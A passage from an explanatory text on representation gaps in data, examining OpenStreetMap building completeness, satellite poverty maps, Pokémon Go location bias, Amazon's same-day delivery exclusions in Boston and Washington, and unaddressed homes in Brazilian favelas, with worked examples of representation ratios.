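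When Herfort and colleagues tested the model on areas they had left out of its training data, its completeness estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a barely mapped city from a well-mapped one, but not to rank two similar cities. The test also depended partly on Microsoft's outlines. If Microsoft's model missed buildings in some kinds of city, the predicted area there would be too low and OpenStreetMap would look too complete. Roads missing from OpenStreetMap could have the same effect, because the road data came from there.

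Measuring completeness by area rather than by number of buildings can hide missing homes. Suppose a district has one warehouse of 5,000 square metres and 100 homes of 50 square metres each. A map with only the warehouse would be 50% complete by area but contain none of the homes. Herfort and colleagues had a good reason to use area, since some datasets outline a terrace of houses as one building and others outline each house separately. But their figures may overstate how many small dwellings are on the map.

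A gap between countries can have a legal cause. OpenStreetMap shows almost no buildings in China's cities, which Herfort and colleagues attribute to legislation that prevents the mapping. The missing buildings are still a representation gap for anyone who uses the map. In most other countries, coverage depends on where volunteers live and what they choose to map. Until 2014, they favoured cities near ones they had already mapped well.

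Rich countries have gaps too. Herfort and colleagues describe Las Vegas as divided, with a few clusters of neighbourhoods that volunteers had mapped very well and large parts they had left blank. In Abidjan, Ivory Coast, some large blocks were complete while entire neighbourhoods were missing. Such divisions could produce racial gaps in a segregated city, but Herfort and colleagues did not compare the mapped and unmapped neighbourhoods by race.

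### What humanitarian mapping changed

Aid organisations often ask volunteers to map a place after a disaster or before a health campaign. The volunteers, who may never have been there, trace buildings and roads from satellite images and add them to OpenStreetMap. Herfort and colleagues used records from the main platform for coordinating this work to estimate how much it has contributed to the map. The table groups cities by the human development of their surrounding region, a measure that combines income, education and health.

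| Human development | Average completeness | Share of mapped building area from humanitarian mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 52% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| High | 17% | 16% |
| Very high | 59% | 2% |

Cities in the least developed regions were mapped more completely than those in the two middle groups, probably because of humanitarian mapping. Without that mapping, completeness in the lowest group would fall from 28% to roughly 13%, slightly below the figure for the high-development group. This is only a rough calculation, because other volunteers might have mapped some of the same buildings anyway. The results suggest that volunteers can close much of a gap when someone directs them to it, and that the places now most likely to be missing are those neither rich enough to have many local mappers nor poor enough to attract a campaign.

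A map made in a single campaign becomes less complete as the city grows. If volunteers map every building in a city and the number of buildings then grows by 5% a year, the map will be only 78% complete after five years. *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data*, an update from Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, found that completeness in many of the least developed cities stayed flat for long periods, which suggested one-off mapping efforts.

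The update covered January 2023 to May 2024, when average completeness rose by 2.8% (apparently percentage points), more slowly than in earlier years. The largest regional increases, of 5% to 6.1%, were in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa. Lagos gained more than any other large city, and four other Nigerian cities were among the top 20. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team now also offers volunteers a tool called fAIr, which uses a model to propose outlines. Li and Knoblauch present it as a way to support local mappers instead of replacing them, but they give no measurements of its effect on completeness.

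Aid groups use these maps to find the people they need to reach, so residents of unmapped buildings could go without help. In a malaria campaign by the Clinton Health Access Initiative, field teams used OpenStreetMap to see which buildings needed treatment such as insecticide spraying. Médecins Sans Frontières used the map to find affected communities during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guinea. A team that relied only on the map would miss any house not on it, though walking every street could correct the omission. Herfort and colleagues list these uses but do not measure how many households the teams missed.

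### Testing building maps in 135 places

A more demanding test is whether a map shows each building in the right place. The World Bank study *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) compared seven global products with reference outlines in 135 cities and communities, many in poorer countries. The reference outlines came from humanitarian mapping, World Bank projects and research datasets. Three of the products contain building outlines, and the other four estimate how much of each grid cell is built up.

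To decide whether a map contained a building, the team divided the area shared by the two outlines by the total area they covered together. A match usually needed a score of at least 0.50, and each outline could match only one building. A correctly sized outline of a square house passes if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width. That allows an error of 3.3 metres for a house 10 metres wide, but only 1.7 metres for one 5 metres wide. The same positioning error can therefore make a small house count as missing but not a large one.

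The team summarized the matches with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of outlines on the map that match a real building) and recall (the share of real buildings that match an outline on the map). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If a town has 80 buildings and a map has 100 outlines, of which 60 match, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67.

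Overture had the best result among the outline products, with a median F1 of 0.786 across the 135 places. The Global Building Atlas scored 0.564 and 3D-GloBFP, a research dataset, scored 0.458. Overture's main fault on this test was outlines that matched no reference building. In the median place, these made up 28% of its outlines, while it contained 93% of the reference buildings.

That result probably overstates how well Overture performs. Overture includes OpenStreetMap data, and many of the reference outlines came from humanitarian mapping in OpenStreetMap, so some matches may compare a drawing with itself. Matched outlines typically had an overlap score of 0.965, which is very high for two people tracing the same roof independently. Balogun and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Overture scored lower against SpaceNet 7, a separate research dataset, even though the team required an overlap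 of only 0.25 there. The sample also favours places where somebody had already paid for good reference data, and those places are less likely to be blank on other maps.

A map can get the total building area about right while putting buildings in the wrong places. 3D-GloBFP had the lowest F1, but its total building area was within about 5% of the reference total in the median place. It might therefore be good enough for estimating a district's population, but a driver using it to find a particular house would often go wrong.

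### Whether accuracy rises with density

The accuracy of the grid products rose with building density, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.75. F1 was generally lowest in areas with fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and highest in those with more than 300. The link was weaker and less consistent for building outlines. These results seem to support the concern that maps are least accurate in sparsely built rural areas.

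Part of the pattern may come from the F1 score itself. Suppose a product marks every one of 100 cells as built up. If 90 cells really contain buildings, its F1 is 0.95, but if only 10 do, its F1 is 0.18. The product scores higher in the dense area even though it is no better there at telling built-up cells from empty ones. Balogun and colleagues used cells 100 metres across and counted a cell as built up if buildings covered at least 0.2% of it, so almost every cell in a dense town qualified.

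Lahrichi and colleagues compared four building datasets against 1.49 million buildings that analysts had outlined by hand, and found that most of the datasets were less accurate in dense cities. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 if a dataset gives the right building area in every grid cell and 0 if it does no better than assuming the average everywhere. Overture's R² was about 0.67 in areas of low and moderate population density but 0.46 in areas with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre, where it omitted about a quarter of the building area.

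These findings are compatible because it is easy to tell that a crowded district contains buildings but much harder to count them. Errors in sparse areas are therefore the main concern for an agency checking whether a remote hamlet exists, while errors in dense areas matter to one estimating how many people need water in a crowded settlement.

### Small buildings and informal settlements

Unmatched outlines in the World Bank benchmark tended to be smaller than matched ones, with a median area of 58 to 72 square metres, depending on the product, compared with 87 to 116. Between 71% and 81% of outlines of 20 to 40 square metres had no match. Some of these may be mistakes, such as a large roof that a model has split into pieces. Others may be real homes that are missing from the reference or slightly out of place on the map.

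The buildings that the products missed are better evidence of omission. Those missed by the Global Building Atlas had a median area of 63 square metres, compared with 98 for those it matched, so it tended to miss smaller buildings. For Overture, both medians were 87 square metres. But many of Overture's matches may involve shared data, so this does not prove that it would find small buildings where no volunteer had traced them.

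Balogun and colleagues removed every outline under 20 square metres to avoid counting drawing errors as buildings, which also removed some of the smallest dwellings. A one-room home measuring 4 by 4 metres covers 16 square metres, so a product could miss a row of them without lowering its score. The reference data included informal settlements in Cape Town, but they grouped this data with other institutional sources, so the published comparison does not show how well the products work in such settlements.

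*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) reports that in Accra, Caracas and Nairobi, a tenth of Microsoft's building outlines were smaller than about 27 to 31 square metres. Fewer than a tenth were therefore below the 20-square-metre cutoff. The share of real dwellings below it could be higher, because a model may miss the smallest ones or merge several into one outline.

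### Which map is missing the buildings

Okyere and colleagues compared detected buildings with OpenStreetMap in five cities. The detections in the table came from Microsoft, except in Berlin, where they came from a dataset that combines Microsoft's and Google's.

| City | Buildings in OpenStreetMap | Detected buildings | OpenStreetMap buildings that overlapped a detected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 791,895 | 1,363,472 | 89% |
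| Accra | 292,038 | 1,316,415 | 46% |
| Berlin | 499,530 | 362,174 | 45% |
| Caracas | 12,395 | 179,303 | 41% |
| Nairobi | 500,238 | 325,532 | 25% |

In cities such as Accra and Caracas, the totals suggest that OpenStreetMap has larger gaps than the detected datasets. Okyere and colleagues concluded that the detected datasets may under-represent these cities, but they treated OpenStreetMap as the reference. In Caracas, Microsoft's model found more than 14 times as many buildings as volunteers had mapped. In Nairobi, OpenStreetMap had more buildings. Mismatches like those behind Berlin's low overlap are not necessarily omissions, since volunteers may divide a terrace into houses that a model outlines as one building.

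An independent reference is therefore essential, and Lahrichi and colleagues' hand-drawn outlines come closest to one, although they do not cover Europe. Against these outlines, Overture's R² was 0.88 in North America, 0.62 in Africa and 0.57 in Asia. Overture omitted 37% of the building area in Asia. Its total for Africa was almost exactly right, but it was less accurate there than in North America because it showed too much building in some places and too little in others. The outlines were drawn from satellite images dating from 2010 to 2020, so some of the apparent excess may be newer construction. In a fast-growing city, new buildings could also offset, in the total, older ones that the map lacks.

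Overture underestimated building area by 13% in high-income countries and 35% in upper-middle-income countries, overestimated it by 18% in lower-middle-income countries, and underestimated it by 24% in low-income countries. Accuracy therefore did not decline steadily from richer to poorer countries. National income is also a crude measure of who is affected, because each income group contains rich and poor neighbourhoods.

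Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, tested whether four building datasets contained the same share of real buildings in different kinds of area within Tanzania and the Philippines. This is like comparing loan approval rates among applicants who would repay, except that researchers can see the missing buildings. Coverage differed most between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap and Overture coverage was also especially unequal between richer and poorer areas, and between densely and thinly populated ones. The biases varied by dataset and country, so an agency that has checked a map in Tanzania cannot assume it will have the same faults in the Philippines.

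### Satellite maps of poverty

Gaps in wealth data could affect who gets help. Household surveys of wealth cover only some places, so researchers train a model to predict wealth from satellite images and use its predictions to fill in the rest of a poverty map. Aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used such maps to choose areas for support.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries. They trained a model on a random 75% of the surveyed areas in each country and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. In seven of the countries, more than half of the surveyed areas were rural, including 94% in India, so rural areas were not generally scarce in the data. The rural share was 42% in the United States, 39% in Peru and 30% in Colombia. These are shares of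 areas, not people, and an urban area may have far more residents than a rural one.

In each of the ten countries, the model's predicted ranking of areas by wealth had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.83 with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. The model ranked urban areas more accurately than rural areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and less accurately in the other seven countries.

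Aiken and colleagues think much of the model's success came from distinguishing towns from countryside. Towns are richer on average, and buildings are easy to see from above, but this helps little in telling which of two villages is poorer. The model seems to have been limited more by what the images show than by how many places the survey covered. It had data on plenty of rural areas but needed more informative data about each one, such as records of phone use. However, the study did not vary the number of surveyed areas, so it cannot rule out that more surveys would also help.

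To see how these errors would affect an aid programme, Aiken and colleagues simulated one that helps the poorest 20% of areas. The table compares the rural share of the areas chosen using the true survey data with that of the areas chosen using the satellite predictions.

| Country | Rural share with survey data | Rural share with satellite predictions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
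| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received too little aid. When a model's estimates are uncertain, they tend to fall close to the average, as a lender's do when a credit score is noisy, so poor rural areas look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, wealth and urban life are less closely linked, and the model apparently overestimated the wealth of some poor urban areas because they were built up.

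In the Philippines, the urban share of the chosen areas fell from 9.7% to 6.4%. That is only about three percentage points, but it means urban areas lost about a third of their places in the programme. The simulation also often selected the wrong areas within each group. Nationwide, between 54% and 71% of the areas it chose were truly among the poorest fifth. When the selection was limited to rural areas, the figure was as low as 38% in one country.

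Setting separate cutoffs for urban and rural areas brought the shares close to those based on survey data, but only when Aiken and colleagues knew which areas were urban. When they predicted this from the same satellite images, the correction did not help, probably because the images contained little additional information. An official list of towns could therefore be more useful to an aid agency than another model trained on the same images.

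The simulation shows that prediction errors can redirect aid, but no real household lost a payment. Real programmes may combine a poverty map with local knowledge, and where no survey exists, the alternative to a flawed map may be to distribute aid at random. Aiken and colleagues chose to study the urban-rural divide partly because it is often linked to race and religion. They did not measure race or religion, so their results cannot show whether any racial group would lose aid.

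### Pokémon Go, a service built on volunteers' locations

In Pokémon Go, a phone game that Niantic released in 2016, players visit real places called PokéStops to collect items and others called gyms to compete. A player with many PokéStops nearby can do more without travelling. Niantic took the locations from its earlier game, Ingress, whose players had proposed places themselves. Its chief executive, John Hanke, described this reuse to Rolling Stone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The game used this list of locations directly, so placing the stops did not require a trained model.

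The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, found an average of 55 Pokémon Go locations in majority-White neighbourhoods and 19 in majority-Black ones. Its analysis took into account population density and the share of young adults, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Is Pokémon Go racially biased?* The newspaper found no evidence that Niantic, the game's developer, had deliberately left out any community.

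The peer-reviewed evidence comes from *Where to catch 'em all?*, in which Juhasz and Hochmair (2017) counted PokéStops in small census areas in parts of South Florida and Boston. They estimated how the count varied with race, ethnicity and land use. Areas with more businesses, tourist photographs, parks and universities had more PokéStops. After they accounted for these differences, areas with higher shares of Black and Hispanic residents still had fewer.

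The adjustment could understate the racial gap. Juhasz and Hochmair measured business activity by listings on Yelp, a review site, and tourism by photographs on Panoramio, a photo-sharing site. Users supply much of the content on both sites, so both may also have sparse data for the neighbourhoods that Ingress players neglected. If so, adjusting for these measures would remove part of the gap that was due to a lack of contributors rather than a lack of businesses or visitors.

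Missing contributors are a likely explanation for the gap, but the evidence about them is weak. The Miami Herald reported that informal surveys in 2013 and 2014 suggested Ingress players were mostly young, male and English-speaking. The surveys did not cover race or income. The average player had spent almost $80 on the game, which suggests some spare money but does not show where players lived or which neighbourhoods they avoided.

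Studies of building maps measure what is missing from the maps but leave the effect on residents uncertain. The Pokémon Go studies show that residents of some neighbourhoods had fewer places to play, but the researchers did not walk the streets to count suitable places that the game lacked. If a neighbourhood had fewer murals, monuments and public buildings, a complete survey would reduce the gap but not close it.

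Letting residents propose places would have directly tested the explanation. Niantic opened a form for new locations soon after the launch, but the Miami Herald reported that the company appeared to have removed the option. The original gap may have come from who played Ingress, but while the form stayed closed, the gap also persisted because of a business decision.

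## Delivery: evidence from service areas and lawsuits

Delivery companies choose which districts to serve, and shoppers can usually look up whether their address qualifies. Outsiders can therefore map the service area without the company's help. A service-area study lays that map over census data and compares the share of each racial group that lives inside the area.

### How a service-area study works

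To check a delivery service for racial bias, a researcher first needs a list of the ZIP codes it serves. In 2016 Amazon's website let shoppers check only one ZIP code at a time, but Bloomberg journalists found the full list in the page's source code and copied it, according to *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) by Knight Lab, a journalism lab at Northwestern University. The journalists took figures on race from a census survey that covers small areas called block groups, then used mapping software to calculate how much of each block group lay within Amazon's delivery area.

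In an invented city with four ZIP codes, the comparison might look like this.

| ZIP code | Eligible for fast delivery | White residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| B | Yes | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| C | No | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| D | No | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The eligible area covers 80% of White residents (48,000 of 60,000) and 40% of Black residents (16,000 of 40,000), so Black residents are half as likely to be eligible for the service.

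The result depends on where the researcher draws the city's boundary. If the company also serves a suburb with 40,000 White residents and no Black ones, including that suburb raises White coverage to 88% and leaves Black coverage at 40%. This matters in practice because, as Metro US reported, Amazon's same-day service reached many miles into the suburbs of some cities while leaving out ZIP codes within the city limits.

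Census figures for small areas are also imprecise. In one Chicago block group of 3,315 people, the survey estimated 687 Black residents with a margin of error of 389, so the true number could have been 300 or 1,000. These errors partly cancel out when a researcher adds up hundreds of block groups. Block groups that straddle the edge of a delivery area are another source of error. If 60% of a block group's land is inside the area, the simplest assumption is that 60% of each racial group lives there too, which is wrong if most of the Black residents live in one apartment building outside it.

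Even perfect census data would not show why the company excluded C and D. The table would be the same if a manager had objected to who lives there, if both areas were an hour's drive from the warehouse, if few residents wanted the service, or if the company's records left out willing customers there.

A researcher could get closer to the reason by comparing ZIP codes with different racial make-ups but similar numbers of customers and distances from a warehouse. Knight Lab reports that Bloomberg asked Amazon for the locations of its customers and warehouses, but Amazon refused to provide them.

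### Amazon's same-day delivery in 2016

In 2015 Amazon began offering free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its paid membership program, in 12 metropolitan areas. By April 2016, when Bloomberg published its analysis, the service had expanded to 27 areas, and about 77.6 million people lived in eligible ZIP codes. The analysis focused on six cities.

In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as White residents to live in an eligible area, GeekWire reported. In New York, Amazon served all of Manhattan, Staten Island and Brooklyn, but not the Bronx or some majority-Black neighbourhoods in Queens. The most striking gap was in Boston, where Amazon left out three ZIP codes covering Roxbury, a central neighbourhood that was about 59% Black and 15% White, but served the neighbourhoods on every side of it.

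Residents of these areas could still get free two-day shipping, which Amazon offered in every residential ZIP code in the continental United States. But Darrow (2016) noted in *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* that many of the excluded areas had few grocery stores and many residents without cars, so fast delivery may have been more useful there than elsewhere. In Chicago, Amazon left out about half a million people on the predominantly Black South Side.

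Amazon said it did not consider race. Its spokesmen said it considered the number of Prime members in an area, local demand, the distance to the nearest warehouse, and whether its delivery partners could work until 9 p.m. every day. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race, but argued that when most paying members in a segregated city live in mainly White districts, basing the decision on membership can reinforce old inequalities.

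Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion from same-day delivery, because Amazon's partners were already driving to the neighbourhoods around it. It may explain more on Chicago's South Side, which is much larger. A blanket rule against Black neighbourhoods doesn't fit Boston either, because Amazon served Mattapan, which was 85% African-American, and the nearby majority-minority cities of Lawrence and Chelsea, according to *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016). The remaining possible explanations are low membership, a shortage of willing delivery partners, or some reason specific to Roxbury. Amazon called the exclusion an "anomaly", which doesn't explain it.

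On April 26, five days after the analysis appeared, Amazon agreed to serve Roxbury and said its local carrier would start within weeks. About three hours earlier, the mayor's office had said that Amazon would not change its policy. In May, Amazon promised same-day delivery to every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered the service. Vanian reported in *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* that the company first had to find more delivery staff, so capacity had probably been a real constraint, though one Amazon could remove by spending money.

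### What customer records leave out

Amazon's list of Prime members recorded who had already joined, but the decision to extend same-day delivery depended partly on who would use it if it were offered. Suppose Eastside and Westside have 10,000 households each, with 3,000 members in Eastside and 1,500 in Westside. If the company offered same-day delivery in both, another 500 households would join in Eastside and another 1,700 in Westside, which has fewer shops. Membership would then be 3,500 in Eastside and 3,200 in Westside. A company that needs 3,000 members to pay for a daily route could serve both districts, but if it relied on its current member list, it would find enough members only in Eastside.

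Whether that is a representation gap depends on the company's goal. If it wanted to serve any district that would reach 3,000 members, better information about Westside would bring the district into the service, which satisfies the working test for missing data. If its policy was to serve only districts that already had 3,000 members, its records were complete, and the fault would be a poor choice of target, because the company should have estimated future customers instead of counting past ones.

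Amazon's statements fit both accounts. One spokesman told Bloomberg that the company looked first at ZIP codes with a high concentration of Prime members, which suggests a policy based on existing customers. Another listed "local demand" separately from the number of members, so Amazon may have had a separate estimate of who would buy.

Low membership can also reflect low demand. If fewer people in Roxbury could afford the annual fee, even a perfect survey of households would have found fewer likely customers there. If residents had lower incomes because of past discrimination in jobs and housing, that would be historical bias. A feedback loop, in which poor service discourages the people whose orders would justify better service, probably had little time to develop, because same-day delivery was only about a year old and members everywhere had previously received much the same two-day service.

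When Amazon extended same-day delivery to Roxbury, it created a natural experiment, but only Amazon has the membership figures needed to judge the result. If membership there rose towards the level of neighbouring areas, the old records had understated demand. If it stayed low, Amazon had judged the district correctly and was now serving it at a loss or for the sake of its reputation.

Commentators soon treated the case as a lesson about algorithms, although no public evidence shows that a trained model chose the delivery areas. An employee with a spreadsheet of members and a map of warehouses could have drawn the same boundary. WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016) used the case to introduce a discussion of how to avoid similar problems, and Spencer Soper, one of the Bloomberg reporters, told Knight Lab that the main lesson was "there can be bias in data". Both points may be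 right in general, but this case is best described as a possible representation gap in customer records, combined with real costs that Amazon never itemized.

### Washington, where Amazon had the data

In June 2022, Amazon stopped using its branded trucks to deliver Prime orders in two Washington ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, and relied on UPS and the US Postal Service instead. Both areas are low-income and predominantly Black. The city sued Amazon in December 2024. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, Amazon internally called the change a delivery "exclusion".

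In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 arrived within two days of checkout. In 2023, 25% did in 20019 and 24% in 20020, while the share for the whole District rose to more than 74%. The about 48,000 Prime members in the two ZIP codes continued to pay the full price of $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

Amazon replied that people had targeted drivers delivering its packages in the two ZIP codes. Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*, quotes a spokesperson who called the change a "deliberate choice" made only to protect drivers and denied that the company's practices were discriminatory or deceptive. The company also said it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products within two days in those ZIP codes since 2022. That figure is compatible with the city's percentages, because it leaves out slower deliveries.

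Missing data can't explain the slower service. Amazon had delivered to the two ZIP codes with its own trucks for years and knew the addresses. According to the lawsuit, nearly half of the residents were members, and they had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years. Amazon had explicitly excluded the area from faster delivery, so better records of customers or streets would not have helped while that rule stood. It gave its reason for the rule after the city sued. The membership figures also weaken the general assumption that poor Black neighbourhoods have little demand for fast delivery, although the figures come from several years after the Roxbury dispute.

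A safety rule can also rest on thin evidence. To judge Amazon's rule, an outsider would need the rate of attacks per delivery, both in the two ZIP codes and in the areas Amazon still served with its own trucks. If drivers reported 20 attacks over 200,000 deliveries in one district and 10 over 50,000 in another, the first would have more attacks, but each delivery in the second would be twice as risky. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) cites a company source who described carjackings and armed robberies of drivers, and reports that carjackings in the two surrounding wards doubled in 2023. That increase came after the decision, so it might explain why Amazon kept the rule but not why it introduced it. Once its trucks had left, Amazon could no longer use its own drivers' experience to judge whether the routes had become safer.

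The city brought the lawsuit under its consumer protection law, alleging that Amazon hid the change from people who were paying for fast delivery. It did not accuse Amazon of racial discrimination, and Attorney General Brian Schwalb said that Amazon had "every right to make operational changes". The city said that when members complained, Amazon's representatives told them that the delays were "never on purpose".

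Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026, and the two sides settled that October for $8.25 million. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on a Washington neighbourhood blog, reprints the attorney general's announcement. Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, nearly half of what affected residents paid during the exclusion, and pay $1 million in penalties. The settlement doesn't forbid future exclusions, but it includes safeguards so that customers can consider any exclusions when deciding whether to pay for Prime.

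A study of where people could buy Prime would have missed this case and shown Washington as fully covered, because Amazon continued to sell memberships in both ZIP codes. The city found the difference by looking at delivery times, which outsiders can't download from a web page.

### Homes without a recognised address

In parts of Brazil, the problem starts with the address. Favelas are poor neighbourhoods where residents built many of the homes themselves, often along alleys that the authorities never named or numbered. In 2022 and 2023, Nogueira interviewed people about their shopping in Paraisópolis, a favela in São Paulo with more than 100,000 residents. *From the borrowed address to the unbiased zip code* (Nogueira, 2025) describes two obstacles that are easy to confuse.

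Retailers and delivery firms explicitly excluded some streets by marking their postcodes as "high-risk" and blocking them in their ordering systems. When a logistics company's GPS detected that a truck had entered such an area, the truck's doors locked automatically. Other homes were excluded by missing data. They stood on alleys with no postcode, so their residents had nothing valid to type into an order form. One woman had her parcels sent to relatives or to her husband's workplace. Another gave the address of a small grocery or a bar and went there every day to check whether her order had come.

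Suppose 600 of a favela's 1,000 homes are on streets with postcodes and the other 400 are on alleys without postcodes. Retailers block every postcode in the area, including new ones.

| Change | Homes that can receive a parcel |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Give every alley a code | 0 |
| Unblock the existing codes | 600 |
| Do both | 1,000 |

An investigator who supplied the missing codes first would see no improvement and might conclude that the missing data was harmless. Once the retailers lifted the block, supplying the same codes would bring deliveries to 400 more homes. The result of the working test therefore depends on which other obstacles are still in place.

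Missing data can also lead a firm to write a rule against delivering to a whole area. Amazon, which delivers in Paraisópolis, says many online retailers block favela addresses because couriers have difficulty reaching the neighbourhoods and finding the homes. Such a rule can remain in place after the maps improve.

### What local couriers changed

In April 2021 a resident of Paraisópolis, Givanildo Pereira, founded Favela Brasil Xpress, a company that takes parcels from the edge of the favela to people's doors. It persuaded the retailer Americanas to unblock the area's postcodes, and other large firms followed. It navigated with a map that community leaders had made during the pandemic to distribute food. It also hired local people, who knew the alleys and the house numbers, which follow no obvious order. *Brazil start-up dares to deliver to favelas* (Scarpinelli, 2021) describes its couriers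 clapping, ringing bells and shouting to find the right person.

By December 2021 the company was delivering 1,800 parcels a day, apparently across all seven favelas it then served. Pereira told Nogueira that it delivered about a million parcels in Paraisópolis alone between April 2022 and March 2023, or roughly 2,700 a day. This is the founder's own figure. Nogueira did not compare Paraisópolis with a similar favela that lacked such a service, and also warns that the community's leaders manage its image and control researchers' access to it.

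Even so, the number is evidence against the idea that retailers had stayed away for lack of customers. The Brazilian research firm Instituto Locomotiva, cited by Marketplace, found that hurdles to delivery had led over 70% of favela residents to give up on buying online. Someone who gives up places no order, so a retailer's sales records would have shown little demand in these areas. Borrowed addresses distort the records further. When a Paraisópolis resident has a television sent to a relative across the city, the retailer records the sale under the relative's neighbourhood.

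Some of the million parcels therefore replaced orders that residents were already having sent to other addresses, and online shopping was growing throughout Brazil at the time. The figure measures demand for home delivery rather than new business.

### What address codes changed

Google and the courier company also gave homes Plus Codes, which are short digital addresses. The system divides the world into a grid by latitude and longitude and keeps dividing each box until a few letters and numbers identify a spot as small as one building. Volunteers from the favela used an app to generate the codes, and the company put up signs showing them. Google's *How we used Plus Codes to create over 14,000 addresses* quotes a resident as saying that before the project "no one found us".

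The timing suggests that unblocking the postcodes and hiring local couriers accounted for most of the early growth in deliveries. Volunteers received the app only in May 2022, a year after the couriers started work. By June 2023 the project had mapped 7,000 homes. Nogueira's figures imply that about 41,000 families lived in Paraisópolis, so at one family per home, roughly one home in six had a code. By then the couriers had delivered most or all of their million parcels.

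Codes may matter more to an ambulance driver from another district, who can't find a door without one, than to a local courier, who can. One resident told a Google employee that ambulances had been unable to find homes. In Favela dos Sonhos, another community near São Paulo, a company that had struggled to deliver gas canisters began using the codes, and a customer said the driver found her house easily. Google chose to publish these accounts, and they don't include delivery times from before and after the codes were introduced.

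The delivery company naPorta has extended the approach by training residents to map their own alleys and checking their work against satellite images. Google says this has given working addresses to over 80,000 people in 55 favelas, but that figure doesn't show how many more parcels arrive.

Brazil's government had given every favela at least one official postcode by October 2025, according to *IBGE data contributes to postal recognition of Favelas and Poor Urban Communities* (Sousa, 2025), an article from the national statistics office. The office had identified 12,348 such communities with about 16.4 million residents, 72.9% of whom were Black or brown, so poor service to favelas mainly affects Black and brown people. It estimated that about 850,000 people had lived in areas without proper street names, numbers or other formal identification.

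With one postcode per favela, an average of about 1,300 people share each code. That may be enough for a form that requires a postcode, but a courier still has to find the right home. The Brazilian government has begun to issue codes for individual streets and alleys, and had created 765 by October 2025, including 279 in the Maré favela in Rio de Janeiro. In its results for 2025, it said the challenge for 2026 would be to sustain local implementation.

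Retailers can also use a new postcode to refuse orders. Before 2021, streets in Paraisópolis with official postcodes were served no better than alleys without them, because firms used the codes to identify which orders to refuse. If a single code covers a whole favela, a retailer can exclude every home in it by blocking that code in its ordering system.

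## Finding gaps by inspecting a dataset

A retailer's sales records don't include the favela residents who gave up on ordering online, so the retailer can't find the gap by studying those records alone. It needs an outside count of the people it could serve, such as a census. It can then calculate a group's representation ratio, which is the group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the people the retailer could serve. A ratio of 1 means that the group has its proportional share of the dataset, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it has half that share.

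Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, of which 600, or 6%, went to Black borrowers. Whether Black borrowers are underrepresented in this data, and by how much, depends on which population the lender compares them with.

| Comparison population | Black share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the lender's area | 12% | 0.50 |
| People who apply for loans | 8% | 0.75 |
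| People the lender approves | 6% | 1.00 |

The model will score applicants, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure for understanding its errors. Comparing the dataset with approved borrowers is close to comparing it with itself, and leaves out everyone the lender refused. The figure for all adults matters if Black residents seldom apply because they expect a refusal or live far from a branch.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. In a random sample of 200 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population should have about ten members, but there is a 12% chance that it will have six or fewer. In that case the sampling method is not at fault, but a model trained on the sample still has too few examples of the group.

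A census can undercount the same people that a dataset leaves out, which makes the gap look smaller. Suppose 10,000 of a city's 100,000 people live in an informal settlement that accounts for 4% of a delivery firm's records. The true ratio of the settlement's share of records to its share of the population is 0.4. If the census counts only half of the settlement but everyone else in the city, the settlement's official share of the population is 5,000 out of 95,000, or 5.3%, and the ratio appears to be 0.76. A count from another kind of source, such as buildings in satellite images, can reveal the error. Herfort and colleagues used a similar outside estimate to measure how complete OpenStreetMap was.

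Analysts can also compare groups with each other instead of with a population. Shahbazi and colleagues describe this measure, the representation rate, as stricter. If the smaller of two groups must be at least 80% as large as the other, a dataset of 1,000 people needs at least 445 from the smaller group. A proportional sample will fail this test if one group is much smaller than the other in the population.

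### Counting combinations of attributes

A group can have a representation ratio of 1 and still have too few examples, as pregnant people did in the medical dataset described earlier. Coverage analysis therefore sets a minimum number of examples rather than a minimum share. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a way to apply that minimum to every combination of attributes.

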